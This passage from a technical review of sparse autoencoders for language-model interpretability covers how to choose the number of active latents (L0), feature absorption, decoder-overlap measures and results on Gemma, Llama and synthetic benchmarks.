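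Absorption also explains the false alarms. A BatchTopK SAE that merges levels needs fewer than 25 latents to represent the features it has learned, but it must still activate 25 on average. The average input also contains about nine features that don't fit in the SAE's dictionary, and activating the wrong latents can partly reconstruct them. Matryoshka training discourages absorption, which would explain why the Matryoshka SAEs' F1 is still rising at an L0 of 25. Another possible reason is that Matryoshka SAEs have more latents that almost never fire when L0 is low, so their scores at an L0 of 20 may be unusually poor.

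The results are consistent with the view that absorption is a fault, that 25 is the correct L0 for this width, and that 20 merely suits a faulty dictionary. But on this view, the correct L0 is harder to find in practice. A researcher who tuned a BatchTopK SAE by its F1 would choose 20 over 25, even though the SAE has less capacity at 20 to represent general and specific features separately.

The best L0 may even differ between latents in the same SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that an intermediate L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others, because BatchTopK applies one threshold to the whole dictionary. JumpReLU is not limited to a single threshold, but on this benchmark it scored almost the same as BatchTopK at L0 values of 20 and 25.

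### Better reconstruction without better features

Matching pursuit has the highest explained variance in the table and the lowest F1. An ordinary SAE scores all its latents at once, whereas matching pursuit selects them one at a time over $k$ steps. At each step it picks the latent that best fits what remains of the activation, then subtracts that latent's contribution. Later choices can therefore correct errors left by earlier ones, whether or not the selected latents' features are present.

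Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested whether matching pursuit exploits overlapping directions by varying the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 and training every SAE at an L0 of 25. Fewer dimensions force the features to overlap more. As overlap increased, the other designs explained less of the variance, but matching pursuit explained more, even though its F1 and direction match fell. More overlapping directions apparently gave it more ways to reconstruct an activation without identifying the features in it.

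Matching pursuit, BatchTopK and JumpReLU probably all reconstruct the data better than a correct dictionary could, based on a rough estimate from the benchmark's published settings. An average input has 25 active features from the 4,096 most common, with a total squared strength of about 620, and nine rarer ones, with a total of about 185. The sum of 805 is close to the 809 implied by the reported activation lengths. Once the part that is constant across inputs is subtracted, a dictionary that contained the 4,096 most common features and detected them perfectly would explain about 76% of the variance. Matching pursuit explains 83.5%, and BatchTopK and JumpReLU explain about 79%.

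In the fifty-feature model, a mixed dictionary could reconstruct the data much better than the correct one only when L0 was below the true value. With too few latents, it can do so at any L0, because the correct dictionary always omits the features it has no latents for. The sparsity–reconstruction curve is therefore less reliable when the dictionary is too narrow, as is probably the case for language models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* gives a more extreme example from a different synthetic dataset, where three of four designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

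### How much of the shortfall width explains

The SAEs' best F1 was 0.88. For comparison, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained logistic regression probes, simple classifiers that learn from labelled examples, to detect each of the 4,096 most common features. The probes reached an average F1 of 0.974, so the activations contain nearly all the information needed for detection. Most of the SAEs' errors therefore cannot be explained by too few dimensions or too much overlap between features.

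Later work closed much of the gap in detection. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Anthropic's model Claude proposed and tested changes to the Matryoshka design, which raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 and direction match from 0.78 to 0.84. One change was to start training with a high $k$ and lower it gradually, which fits the earlier finding that SAEs recover more easily from an L0 that is too high than from one that is too low. A reader of the post reported an F1 of 0.989 from a different method, which switches off any active latent that contributes little to the reconstruction. This switched off roughly a third of the active latents, so the best L0 for training may be higher than the best L0 for use.

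These scores may overstate the design's performance, because the design was repeatedly adjusted against a single synthetic dataset. The post's author suspected this, and attempts to confirm the improvements on language models had produced no clear result.

Direction match has a lower ceiling. In a comment under the post, its author describes training a decoder with 4,096 latents that received the *true* feature activations, so every latent fired exactly when it should. Its direction match was still only about 0.87. Hedging can produce this result without a single detection error. Suppose "animal" always occurs with exactly one of four equally common species, and none of the species has its own latent. If all strengths are 1, the "animal" latent reconstructs best when its direction is the "animal" feature plus a quarter of each species. Its cosine similarity with "animal" is then

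$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 4 \times (1/4)^2}} \approx 0.89$$

No choice of L0 changes this, because the latent already fires on the right inputs. Learning perfect directions would require more latents or a different training objective.

### What the benchmark assumes

Like the smaller synthetic models, the benchmark assumes that features are directions that add together, so an SAE could do well on it and still fail on a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also had to guess the number of features, the strength of the correlations and the shape of the hierarchy, since nobody knows these for a language model. Real models may also have structure that the benchmark omits.

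They tested some of these guesses by varying them one at a time. Stronger correlations raised explained variance for most designs and slightly lowered F1, as expected from hedging. Increasing the hierarchy from three levels below the top to six didn't change the ranking of the designs much. Making feature strengths more variable had a larger effect. It improved direction match but lowered F1 for every design, because weak features became hard to distinguish from the interference caused by overlapping directions. In that setting the number of features present is still known exactly, but an SAE cannot detect all of them, and the L0 that gives the best F1 could move away from the true count.

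The published variations do not test whether a deeper hierarchy or more variable strengths would change the best L0. They compare designs at a single L0 of 25, or at an L0 scaled in proportion when features become rarer.

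## Training sweeps on language models

The true features of a language model are unknown, so researchers who train the same SAE at many L0 values can't compare its latents with them and have to judge the results indirectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how much the latents' decoder directions overlap and how well the latents detect concepts that people have labelled.

### Decoder overlap

Decoder overlap, written $c_{\text{dec}}$, is the mean absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions. For $h$ latents with directions $d_1, \dots, d_h$,

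$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \lvert\cos(d_i, d_j)\rvert$$

The calculation needs only the decoder matrix, with no text or labels. It rests on the idea that latents which have all taken in the same extra feature must point partly the same way. In the theorem behind it, $f_1, \dots, f_h$ and a further feature $g$ are perpendicular, and latent $i$ has the direction

$$d_i = \sqrt{1-\gamma_i^2}\,f_i + \gamma_i\,g$$

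Latents $i$ and $j$ share only $g$, so their cosine similarity is $\gamma_i\gamma_j$. This makes $c_{\text{dec}}$ zero if every latent is pure and positive if at least two latents contain some of $g$.

For example, latents for "Paris", "Rome" and "Madrid" could share the feature "capital city", $g$. If each latent contains $\gamma = 0.3$ of $g$, every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.09, so $c_{\text{dec}}$ is 0.09. If the "Madrid" latent contains none of $g$, only the "Paris" and "Rome" latents overlap, and $c_{\text{dec}}$ falls to 0.03. If the "Madrid" latent instead contains $-0.3$ of $g$, two of the similarities become negative, but $c_{\text{dec}}$ stays at 0.09 because it averages absolute values. The measure therefore responds to negative mixing as well as positive.

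In the theorem, $g$ has no latent of its own, as when a dictionary is too narrow. When the problem is a low L0, $g$ may well have its own latent, which makes the overlap larger. Suppose the three latents are "Paris" and "Rome", each with $\gamma = 0.3$, and a pure "capital city". The cosine similarity is 0.09 between "Paris" and "Rome" and 0.3 between each of them and "capital city", which gives a $c_{\text{dec}}$ of 0.23.

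The theorem makes a high $c_{\text{dec}}$ a warning sign, but it gives less reason to trust a low one, because blended latents can also produce a low value. The two blended latents in the "Canada" example, $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(f_3+f_4)/\sqrt{2}$, are perpendicular, so their overlap is zero even though neither matches a feature.

In language models, latent directions overlap somewhat by chance, because random directions are almost never exactly perpendicular. In $d$ dimensions, their mean absolute cosine similarity is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$, or 0.0166 for the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect systematic mixing to outweigh this noise. That is plausible if many latents share one very common feature, but averaging over all pairs dilutes mixing within small groups. For example, if each latent in an SAE with 32,768 latents had a cosine similarity of 0.3 with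 100 others and overlapped with the rest only by chance, the average, $c_{\text{dec}}$, would rise from 0.0166 to 0.0175.

### Results on Gemma and Llama

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. They varied L0, with three random seeds per value, and trained each SAE on 500 million tokens from the Pile, a public text dataset. They then measured $c_{\text{dec}}$ and tested the latents on a benchmark of more than 100 k-sparse probing tasks, which gives an F1 score. In each task, a classifier has to detect a labelled concept from only $k$ latents.

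A separate comparison at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B used a billion training tokens and included JumpReLU SAEs.

| Model and layer | Design | How $c_{\text{dec}}$ changes with L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 5 | BatchTopK | Rises sharply at low L0; long, shallow region above about 200 that contains the lowest point |
| Llama 3.2 1B, layer 7 | BatchTopK | Clear minimum, as in the synthetic models |
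| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | BatchTopK | Lowest around 200, then rises |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | JumpReLU | Lowest around 250–300, then rises only a little |

In the first two sweeps, the bend just before $c_{\text{dec}}$ jumped was near an L0 of 200, where probing also worked best. At layer 12, the best probing scores again came near the bend. At low L0, the JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs behaved similarly, with high overlap and poor probing scores. At high L0, the JumpReLU SAEs had less overlap than the BatchTopK SAEs and did much better at probing.

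These results are the main evidence that the mixing found in synthetic data also affects language models. The theory predicts the sharp rise in overlap at low L0, and probing results are also poor there in both models. The evidence against a high L0 is less consistent because it depends on the layer and the SAE design.

### How far to trust the bend

In the synthetic experiments, the best L0 was where $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest. For language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead use the bend in the $c_{\text{dec}}$ curve, because the lowest point at layer 5 of Gemma lies in a broad, nearly flat region. They give no formula for locating the bend, so a researcher has to find it by eye. Having the probing scores at hand while doing so makes it easier to see agreement between the bend and the scores.

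They recommend using $c_{\text{dec}}$ to rule out clearly wrong values, especially ones that are too low, rather than to find an exact optimum. Where labelled tasks exist, they advise using it alongside probing. They consider it most useful for models of biology or chemistry, which may have no probing benchmark.

The bend may be near 200 in both models because they have about the same number of features active per token, or because the experiments were similar. The SAEs in the first two sweeps had the same width and training text, and the models' activations are of similar length (2,304 and 2,048 numbers). The previous section's reasoning about narrow dictionaries implies that a wider SAE should have a higher best L0. The estimate of 200 is for SAEs of one width, and repeating the sweep at 16,384 and 131,072 latents would show whether the bend moves.

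The experiments cover only a few layers of two small models, because every sweep requires training many SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso added a BatchTopK sweep at layer 20 of Gemma, and they see no reason to expect different behaviour elsewhere. That is reasonable for the general pattern, but the exact value could vary with depth or model size.

Probing scores vary only modestly with L0, ranging from roughly 0.78 to 0.84 at layer 12 across L0 values that reach into the thousands. Other design choices can affect them more. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) changed how the encoder scores latents, using cosine similarity instead of the usual inner product. At the same L0, accuracy with a single latent rose from 0.667 to about 0.81 on eight probing datasets. The improvement was still 8 to 11 points in SAEs with 10 or 160 active latents. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but a low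 probing score can evidently come from the encoder as well as from a wrong L0.

The measure $c_{\text{dec}}$ does not depend on the probing labels, so its agreement with the probing results at low L0 is good evidence that a very low L0 harms the latents. The agreement is weaker evidence that the latents at an L0 of 200 are correct, because neither measure compares latents with the model's own features. Probing tests concepts that people chose to label, and an SAE could do well on these while dividing up the model's own concepts wrongly.

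### Low overlap without correct features

$c_{\text{dec}}$ could be low at a high L0 even if the latents are no better there. SAE training usually starts from random directions, which overlap very little, so an untrained SAE would have a very low $c_{\text{dec}}$. When an SAE can use thousands of latents per token, many different dictionaries reconstruct the data well, so training may not move the latents far from where they began. Overlap would then stay low because the SAE had learned little.

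This cannot be the full explanation, because overlap did rise at high L0 in the BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12, but it might still contribute to the long, flat region at layer 5. Measuring how far the latents moved during training would help settle this. Latents that never fire cause a similar problem, because they may keep nearly random directions and pull the average towards the background level. If their number changes with L0, $c_{\text{dec}}$ can change even when the other latents do not.

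Overlap can also be high without mixing, because an SAE may cover a continuously varying concept with many latents that point in similar directions. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) looked for this in the Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Latents were much closer to their nearest neighbours than random directions would be. Very close neighbours were rare, although in some SAEs between 10 and 100 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with another latent.

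A low L0 might encourage this kind of splitting because it could reduce the number of active latents: one latent at exactly the right position on the continuum can replace two that approximate it together. If so, $c_{\text{dec}}$ will rise as L0 falls even if no latent mixes unrelated features. A researcher who minimised $c_{\text{dec}}$ would then choose a higher L0 to get broader latents. That may be sensible, but it would not show that the narrower latents were wrong.

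The result may also depend on which overlaps one counts. In Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, TopK SAEs with 131,072 latents reconstruct activations from Llama 3.1 8B:

| L0 | Median overlap | 90th-percentile overlap | Latents that never fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.127 | 0.313 | 88.0% |
| 64 | 0.097 | 0.360 | 80.2% |
| 128 | 0.100 | 0.438 | 80.3% |

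These values are far too high for typical pairs of directions in a 4,096-dimensional space, so they probably refer to each latent's closest neighbours. An L0 of 32 looks worst by the median but best by the 90th percentile. Because at least 80% of the latents are inactive, the table is weak evidence about which L0 is better, but it does show that a single average can hide opposite trends in different parts of the dictionary.

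$c_{\text{dec}}$ does not depend on the encoder, so it cannot detect latents like those in Bal's experiment that had the right direction but never fired for their feature. Changing the threshold of a trained SAE changes its L0 and the tokens on which its latents fire, but does not change $c_{\text{dec}}$. The measure can therefore help to choose an L0 for training an SAE, but not for using it afterwards.

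### Too sparse for some latents, too dense for others

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also made histograms of how strongly the decoder directions project onto training activations, using four BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. A latent that contains parts of many features should have at least a small positive or negative projection on many unrelated tokens, so more mixing should make the histogram's central peak wider.

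| L0 | Central peak | Large positive projections |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Wide | No separate group described |
| 200 | Much narrower | No separate group described |
| 750 | Narrower still | A large hump above 10 |
| 2,000 | Wide | No separate group described |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that in the SAE with an L0 of 750, some latents have become purer while others have begun to mix features. If so, that L0 is too low for some latents and too high for others in the same dictionary.

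The histogram alone cannot confirm this interpretation, because it pools all the latents. Even a pure latent should project strongly onto tokens that contain its feature and weakly onto the rest, producing a narrow peak and a separate group of large values. In an SAE with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 750, the average latent is active on 2.3% of tokens, so ordinary activity could account for some of the hump. BatchTopK SAEs do worse on probing at high L0, which supports the interpretation, but separate histograms for individual latents would test it more directly.

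Whatever the cause of the hump, BatchTopK's single threshold is a good reason to expect the problem. Suppose one feature has a strength of 5 when present, but interference can raise its latent's score to 1.5 when the feature is absent. A second feature has a strength of 1, with interference of up to 0.3. Any threshold low enough for the second latent to fire on its feature also lets the first fire on interference, so no single threshold suits both. Separate thresholds of 2 and 0.5 would work.

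JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, which may be why it works better than BatchTopK at a high L0. In the trained JumpReLU SAEs, the thresholds varied more between latents as L0 rose. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that the encoder offsets varied much more in BatchTopK SAEs than in JumpReLU ones. An offset can partly replace an individual threshold by raising or lowering a latent's score before selection, but it also changes the activation passed to the decoder. The two designs are also trained differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the thresholds.

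This difficulty largely did not arise in the synthetic models with 5 and 50 features, because all their features had strengths close to 1. In a language model, L0 is only the sum of the latents' firing rates. Suppose two latents should fire on 10% and 2% of tokens but fire on 7% and 5% instead. Together they still contribute the correct 0.12 to L0, although both rates are wrong. An SAE can therefore have the correct L0 even if none of its latents fires at the correct rate.

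In the same model, at layer 12, overlap was lowest at around 200 active latents for one SAE design and at 250–300 for the other. This weakens the idea of one correct number but doesn't rule it out. If a model has definite features, each should have a correct firing rate, and for a given dictionary and text those rates add up to a correct total. But a good SAE has to do more than reach that total, and the setting that works best in practice can depend on how the SAE distributes its active latents.

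### Choosing L0 by description length

Other researchers have tried to choose L0 without assuming that there is a true value to recover. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a code for sending a model's activations to someone else, and prefer the SAE that needs the fewest bits. For each active latent, the sender must identify the latent and give its activation. With $D$ latents and $B$ bits for each activation, the description length is at most about

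$$\text{L0}\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

An SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per activation needs 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 numbers of the original activation at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. A dictionary with a separate entry for every possible 128-token text would need only one active latent, but Ayonrinde and colleagues report that this would take 13,993 bits. Their formula actually gives about 2,006, because it adds the 7 bits for the activation to the 1,999 needed to identify the entry, whereas the published figure multiplies them. With the corrected figure, the SAE's code is still the shortest, but by much less. The comparison also favors the SAE because it explains only 93% of the variance, while the other two codes lose nothing.

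In its main experiment, "Interpretability as Compression" trained SAEs of different widths on images of handwritten digits and compared those with the same reconstruction error. The sparsest SAEs learned latents that looked like whole digits, and the densest learned small fragments. The SAE that gave the shortest description of the images had a sparsity between these extremes, and its latents resembled pen strokes that could be reused in several digits.

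This does not tell a researcher which L0 to use at a given width. If $D$ is fixed, the formula gives a length proportional to L0, so the shortest description is always the sparsest one that keeps the error acceptable. The researcher still has to decide how much error to accept. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso similarly object that the method is hard to use in practice because it can only compare SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction.

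Description length can also favour the combined latents that Ayonrinde and colleagues' theory treats as errors. They compare a dictionary of two features, $A$ and $B$, with the kind Till described, which has separate latents for "only $A$", "only $B$" and "both". The three-latent dictionary has a lower L0, but this does not guarantee a shorter description. Here they calculate description length from how unpredictable each latent is.

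If two features each occur on 10% of inputs and are independent, they occur together on 1%, and the two-latent dictionary needs 0.938 bits per input while the three-latent dictionary needs 0.954. If they occur together on 5% of inputs, the two-latent dictionary still needs 0.938 bits, but the three-latent dictionary needs only 0.859. Minimising description length therefore prevents some unnecessary splitting, but it favours latents for combinations of strongly correlated features. This is a fault if the aim is to recover the features that produced the data rather than to describe the data compactly.

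### Letting the number vary by input

Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, set the number of active latents separately for each input. If decoder directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the squared length of an activation equals the sum of the squared latent activations:

$$\lVert x\rVert^2 = \sum_i a_i^2$$

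The top-AFA rule (for "approximate feature activation") adds latents until their combined size is close to the length of the input. In the "Canada" example, the squared length of the input is 4. Each of the four pure latents has an activation of 1, so the rule activates all four.

But the rule works equally well with the mixed dictionary. Each of the two blended latents has an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, and the squares of these activations also add up to 4, so the rule stops after two latents. The rule finds the right number of latents for a given dictionary but doesn't show whether the dictionary is right.

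The rule is only approximate when directions overlap. Lee and colleagues prove a bound on the error that depends on $\varepsilon(h-1)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest overlap between any two latents. This product must be well below 1 for the bound to be useful. In their experiments on GPT-2, $h$ is 12,288, so an overlap of 0.01 between one pair would make the product about 123. The evidence for the rule is therefore empirical. It reconstructed activations better than TopK and BatchTopK at two of the three layers tested, but only with an additional loss term with a weight of 1/32. Other weights gave worse results than TopK. The method therefore requires choosing this weight instead of $k$, and better reconstruction is not good evidence of better features.

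It also seems to produce L0 values well above what researchers usually consider practical, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note. In *ClasSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) later ran it on image embeddings and got an average L0 of 1,184, while most of the other designs in their comparison were set to about 380. Its reconstruction explained 99.1% of the variance, compared with 97.3% for BatchTopK. Because image embeddings are not language-model activations, the figure of 1,184 has no direct bearing on the estimate of 200 for Gemma.

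*SoftSAE* (2026) also varies the number of active latents by input, but it learns during training how many to use. The number rises with the complexity of the text or image. This avoids TopK's fixed count but does not by itself establish the right average number, and it requires more compute.

### Adjusting L0 during training

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's automatic procedure avoids a full sweep by searching for the lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$ within a single training run. It changes L0 slightly, trains for another 100 steps and measures $c_{\text{dec}}$ again, averaging over recent steps to reduce noise. It estimates the slope by dividing the change in $c_{\text{dec}}$ by the change in L0, and an optimiser uses this slope to choose the next L0.

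The flat region above the bend makes this difficult. The slope there is small compared with the noise, and overlap takes many steps to respond to a new L0, so the procedure can easily overshoot. The procedure adds a small bias to the estimated slope to keep L0 moving down through this region. The bias is negative in the printed formula, which would push L0 up under ordinary gradient descent, so the sign may be a misprint. The procedure is meant to avoid the need to choose a single L0, but on language models a researcher still has to tune the starting L0, the size of the bias and limits on each step.

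Chaudhry and colleagues found a similar gap between results on synthetic data and on language models. One of the methods they tested, adaptive lasso, reduces the sparsity penalty for latents that are often active. On synthetic data with 16 active features per input and no built-in overlap, it settled near the true number of active features, much as the JumpReLU SAEs did on the fifty-feature data. On activations from the small language model Pythia 70M, it became unstable and often collapsed.

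They disagree with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso about what such a method is for. In their view, sparsity is a fixed property of the data in classical signal recovery but a design choice in the study of language models, where researchers balance interpretability against reconstruction. They therefore consider it a disadvantage that adaptive lasso settles on one sparsity level. The disagreement is mainly about the purpose of an SAE, since their experiments do not test whether latents in a language model match its features better at one L0 than at another.

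### Are most public SAEs too sparse?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most of the SAEs they surveyed have too low an L0, because it is less than half the L0 at the bend. If a too-low L0 affects nearly every latent, as it did in the fifty-feature model, much of the research that uses these SAEs has relied on latents that mix features.

They suggest that this could help explain disappointing results with steering, where researchers add a latent's direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Adding a mixed direction could make an activation represent a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish at once, a combination that would never have occurred in the model's training. A latent with negative mixing could add the opposite of a feature, which may not correspond to any concept. They did not test this explanation with steering experiments.

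The claim is most convincing for SAEs that resemble the ones in the sweeps. An SAE of similar width for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 20 or 50, is well below the bend, where overlap and probing results are both worse. For other public SAEs, the comparison assumes that the estimate holds for different models, layers and widths.

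## Comparing released dictionaries at different sparsities

Released SAEs let researchers compare many L0 values on one language model without training new SAEs. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) did this in *A is for Absorption* for a simple concept, the first letter of a word. They tested all the Gemma Scope residual-stream SAEs with 16k or 65k latents for Gemma 2 2B. Every word has a known first letter, so they could score a latent without judging what it means.

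For each letter, a linear probe was trained on the model's full activations. Each SAE's latent for that letter is the one whose encoder direction is most similar to the probe's. Each SAE therefore has its own "starts with S" latent, which can be compared with the matching latents in SAEs with other L0 values. The results pool SAEs from many layers and two widths, and the two widths also differ in training length, so L0 is not the only variable.

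### A "starts with S" latent that misses "short"

One of these SAEs, for layer 3, has 16k latents and an L0 of 59. Its latent 6510 detects words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most such words but not on "short", even though the probe detects the S there and the model can spell the word. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead.

The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction as latent 6510 does.

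To check whether the model uses this component, Chanin and colleagues set latents to zero one at a time. They measured how much this reduced the gap between the model's score for the correct letter and its average score for the other letters. Removing latent 1085 reduced the gap by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. After they took the probe's direction out of latent 1085, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. The information about this word's first letter therefore came from the "short" latent.

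Absorption is harder to notice than ordinary splitting. In a layer 0 SAE with an L0 of 105, splitting produces one latent that responds to words starting with a lowercase "l" and another that responds to words starting with a capital "L". A researcher can find both and use them together. With absorption, a latent can seem to detect all words starting with "S" but fail to respond to some of them, and a researcher can't see these exceptions by looking at the examples that activate it most strongly.

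### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Let $f_1$ be "starts with S" and $f_2$ be "short", with perpendicular directions of length 1. The second never occurs without the first. Chanin and colleagues describe a family of SAEs in which $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (complete absorption):

| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction | Activation on another S word | Activation on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
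| General latent | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ | 1 | $1 - \delta$ |
| Specific latent | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ | 0 | 1 |

On "short", the two latents together produce $(1-\delta)f_1 + f_2 + \delta f_1 = f_1 + f_2$, so the reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$. The sum of the activations, however, falls from 2 to 1 as $\delta$ rises. If $p_{10}$ is the probability of another S word and $p_{11}$ the probability of "short", the average L1 penalty is proportional to

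$$p_{10} + (2-\delta)\,p_{11}$$

Training can therefore lower the loss by increasing absorption.

In the proof, the specific latent's decoder direction gets longer as $\delta$ rises, which exaggerates the benefit of absorption. If we fix its length at 1, the sum on "short" is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which still falls, but only from 2 to 1.41.

Gemma Scope's JumpReLU penalty counts active latents instead of adding up their activations. On "short", two latents stay active until the general latent's score, $1-\delta$, falls below its threshold. Then only one is active, and the penalty drops by the full amount for one latent.

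Real features vary in strength, which makes complete absorption less accurate. In a toy experiment where a general feature's strength varied, its latent had an activation of 1 when the feature occurred alone. When a specific feature was also present and both were at full strength, the activation was only 0.22, and when the general feature's strength fell to 0.75, the latent did not fire. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. A weaker form appeared even when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time.

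The paper also reports absorption in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no sparsity penalty. The data had 12 features and the SAE had an L0 of 2. By the stated probabilities, an input contains 2.14 features on average: 0.4 from the general feature, 0.24 from the specific one and 1.5 from the other ten. The L0 was therefore slightly too low, which the paper does not point out. Absorption removes the need for a second latent on 24% of inputs, so the SAE needs only 1.90 active latents on average, which is within its limit. At an L0 of 2.14 or more, pure latents could reconstruct the data perfectly, and the loss would no longer favour absorption.

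By contrast, using one fewer active latent always lowers a sparsity penalty, whatever the L0. This difference between the two kinds of design probably matters less in language models. An SAE for a language model always has some error left, so whenever absorption frees an active latent, the SAE can use another to reduce that error. The gain should shrink as L0 rises, because the next most useful latent then contributes less. Raising L0 should therefore reduce absorption gradually, with no definite point at which absorption stops.

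### Absorption, precision and recall as L0 changes

Chanin and colleagues counted absorption in a language model by first finding words where the probe correctly detected the first letter but none of the SAE's main latents for that letter fired. They counted such a word as absorption if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and that latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of these words divided by the number of words the probe correctly classified as starting with the letter.

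The absorption rate was higher in SAEs with a lower L0 and in wider SAEs. Feature splitting, counted when adding another latent to a k-sparse probe raised its F1 by more than 0.03, was also more frequent at low L0. A low L0 therefore fragments general concepts, both by dividing them among several latents and by causing some latents to miss examples they should fire on.

Two details of the absorption measure could distort the trend in opposite directions. The measure counts only cases where a single latent dominates, so it excludes those where several latents share the absorbed direction. Such cases are probably more common when more latents are active, so the measure may miss more absorption at high L0. The measure also counts a word only if all the latents for a split concept are inactive. Concepts are split more often at low L0, so this rule may miss more absorption there. The measure stops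 working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B because attention has by then moved the letter information to another token.

SAEBench, a public benchmark by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), uses an adapted absorption score that measures how much of the probe's direction each latent contributes. This doesn't require removing latents from the model, so the score can cover every layer. Sparser SAEs generally show more absorption on this score too.

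Precision and recall changed in the same directions as in the synthetic benchmark. At low L0, a first-letter latent was usually right when it fired but missed many words. At high L0, it fired on more of the words that start with its letter, but also on more that don't. Absorption explains only some of the missed words, since a latent with a high threshold can also miss words where no other latent fires in its place.

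The average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25–50 in layers 0–12 and 50–100 in layers 13–25. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, using a different test on the same model, favour a much higher L0 of around 200. Estimates of the best L0 therefore depend heavily on the test used.

The best L0 varied even among first letters. It was the lowest available for rare letters such as Z and around 30–50 for other letters. Chanin and colleagues therefore warn against inferring an optimal L0 from the averages. The variation fits the earlier suspicion that one L0 can be too high for some latents in a dictionary and too low for others.

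The best sparsity also depends on what the latents are used for. In another experiment, the researchers tried to make the model give a wrong first letter by switching off the latent for the correct letter and activating the latent for a different one. This worked best at an L0 of 75–150 in layers 0–9, whereas detection in the early layers was best at 25–50. Success varied widely across words and letters, so the range is approximate. Still, changing the model's behaviour may require a higher L0 than detecting the same concept.

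### What happens to the set of active latents

A latent can also stop firing when the surrounding text changes. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested this by adding adjectives to nouns. If latents correspond to separate concepts, "shovel" in "yellow shovel" should still activate the latents it activates alone, and perhaps some for "yellow".

Bolik and colleagues used 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each and recorded the latents active on the noun. If $S_0$ is the set for the noun alone and $S_k$ the set after $k$ adjectives, the *lost-latent rate* is

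$$R_k = \frac{\lvert S_0 \setminus S_k\rvert}{\lvert S_0\rvert}$$

For example, if "shovel" activates 20 latents and 8 of them are inactive in "yellow shovel", the rate is 40%. The measure compares two sets of latents within one SAE, so rates can be compared between SAEs without pairing their latents.

The test covered five Gemma 3 models, using Gemma Scope 2 SAEs with 16k and 256k latents at all three sparsity settings (small, medium and large L0). It also covered SAEs for GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The noun typically lost 20–60% of its latents. This share rose with the number of adjectives and often with depth, and the first adjective usually had the largest effect.

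The paper describes these trends as broadly consistent across SAE types and does not single out an effect of L0. At a similar rate, an SAE with a higher L0 still loses more latents. At 40%, an SAE with 15 active latents loses 6, while one with 100 loses 40.

Absorption could cause some of the loss. Bolik and colleagues doubt it is the main cause, because the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs show similar trends to the other suites even though they use Matryoshka training, which reduces absorption. This evidence is indirect, since the suites also differ in language model, width and design. Comparing the small and large settings within Gemma Scope 2 would be a better test. Absorption should be more common at the small setting, so if it were the main cause, the lost-latent rate should be higher there.

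Much of the loss may come from scores that fall just below a threshold. In the 270M model, Bolik and colleagues examined lost latents that had been active in an earlier layer and found that about 80% had scores on the noun that were below their thresholds but not strongly negative. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) reports that the median active latent at layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B had an activation only 1.67 times its threshold. A change in context that lowered every score by 40% would therefore switch off half of the active latents, even if the model still represented all the same concepts.

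The adjective may also change the model's representation of the noun. "Shovel" has different activations by itself than in "yellow shovel", and an accurate SAE should reflect that. The lost-latent rate therefore combines changes in the model's representation with faults in the SAE, which could make it hard to see an effect of L0 on those faults.

### Agreement with human categories

L0 has a clearer effect in another experiment by Bolik and colleagues. They grouped words such as "hawk" and "penguin" by the overlap of their active latents, then compared the groups with human categories such as "bird". Overlap was measured by Jaccard similarity, the number of latents active for both words divided by the number active for at least one. The table shows the agreement at the best layer for each SAE setting, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The last column uses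 the model's full activations instead of latents.

| Gemma 3 model | 16k, small L0 | 16k, large L0 | 256k, small L0 | 256k, large L0 | Full activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
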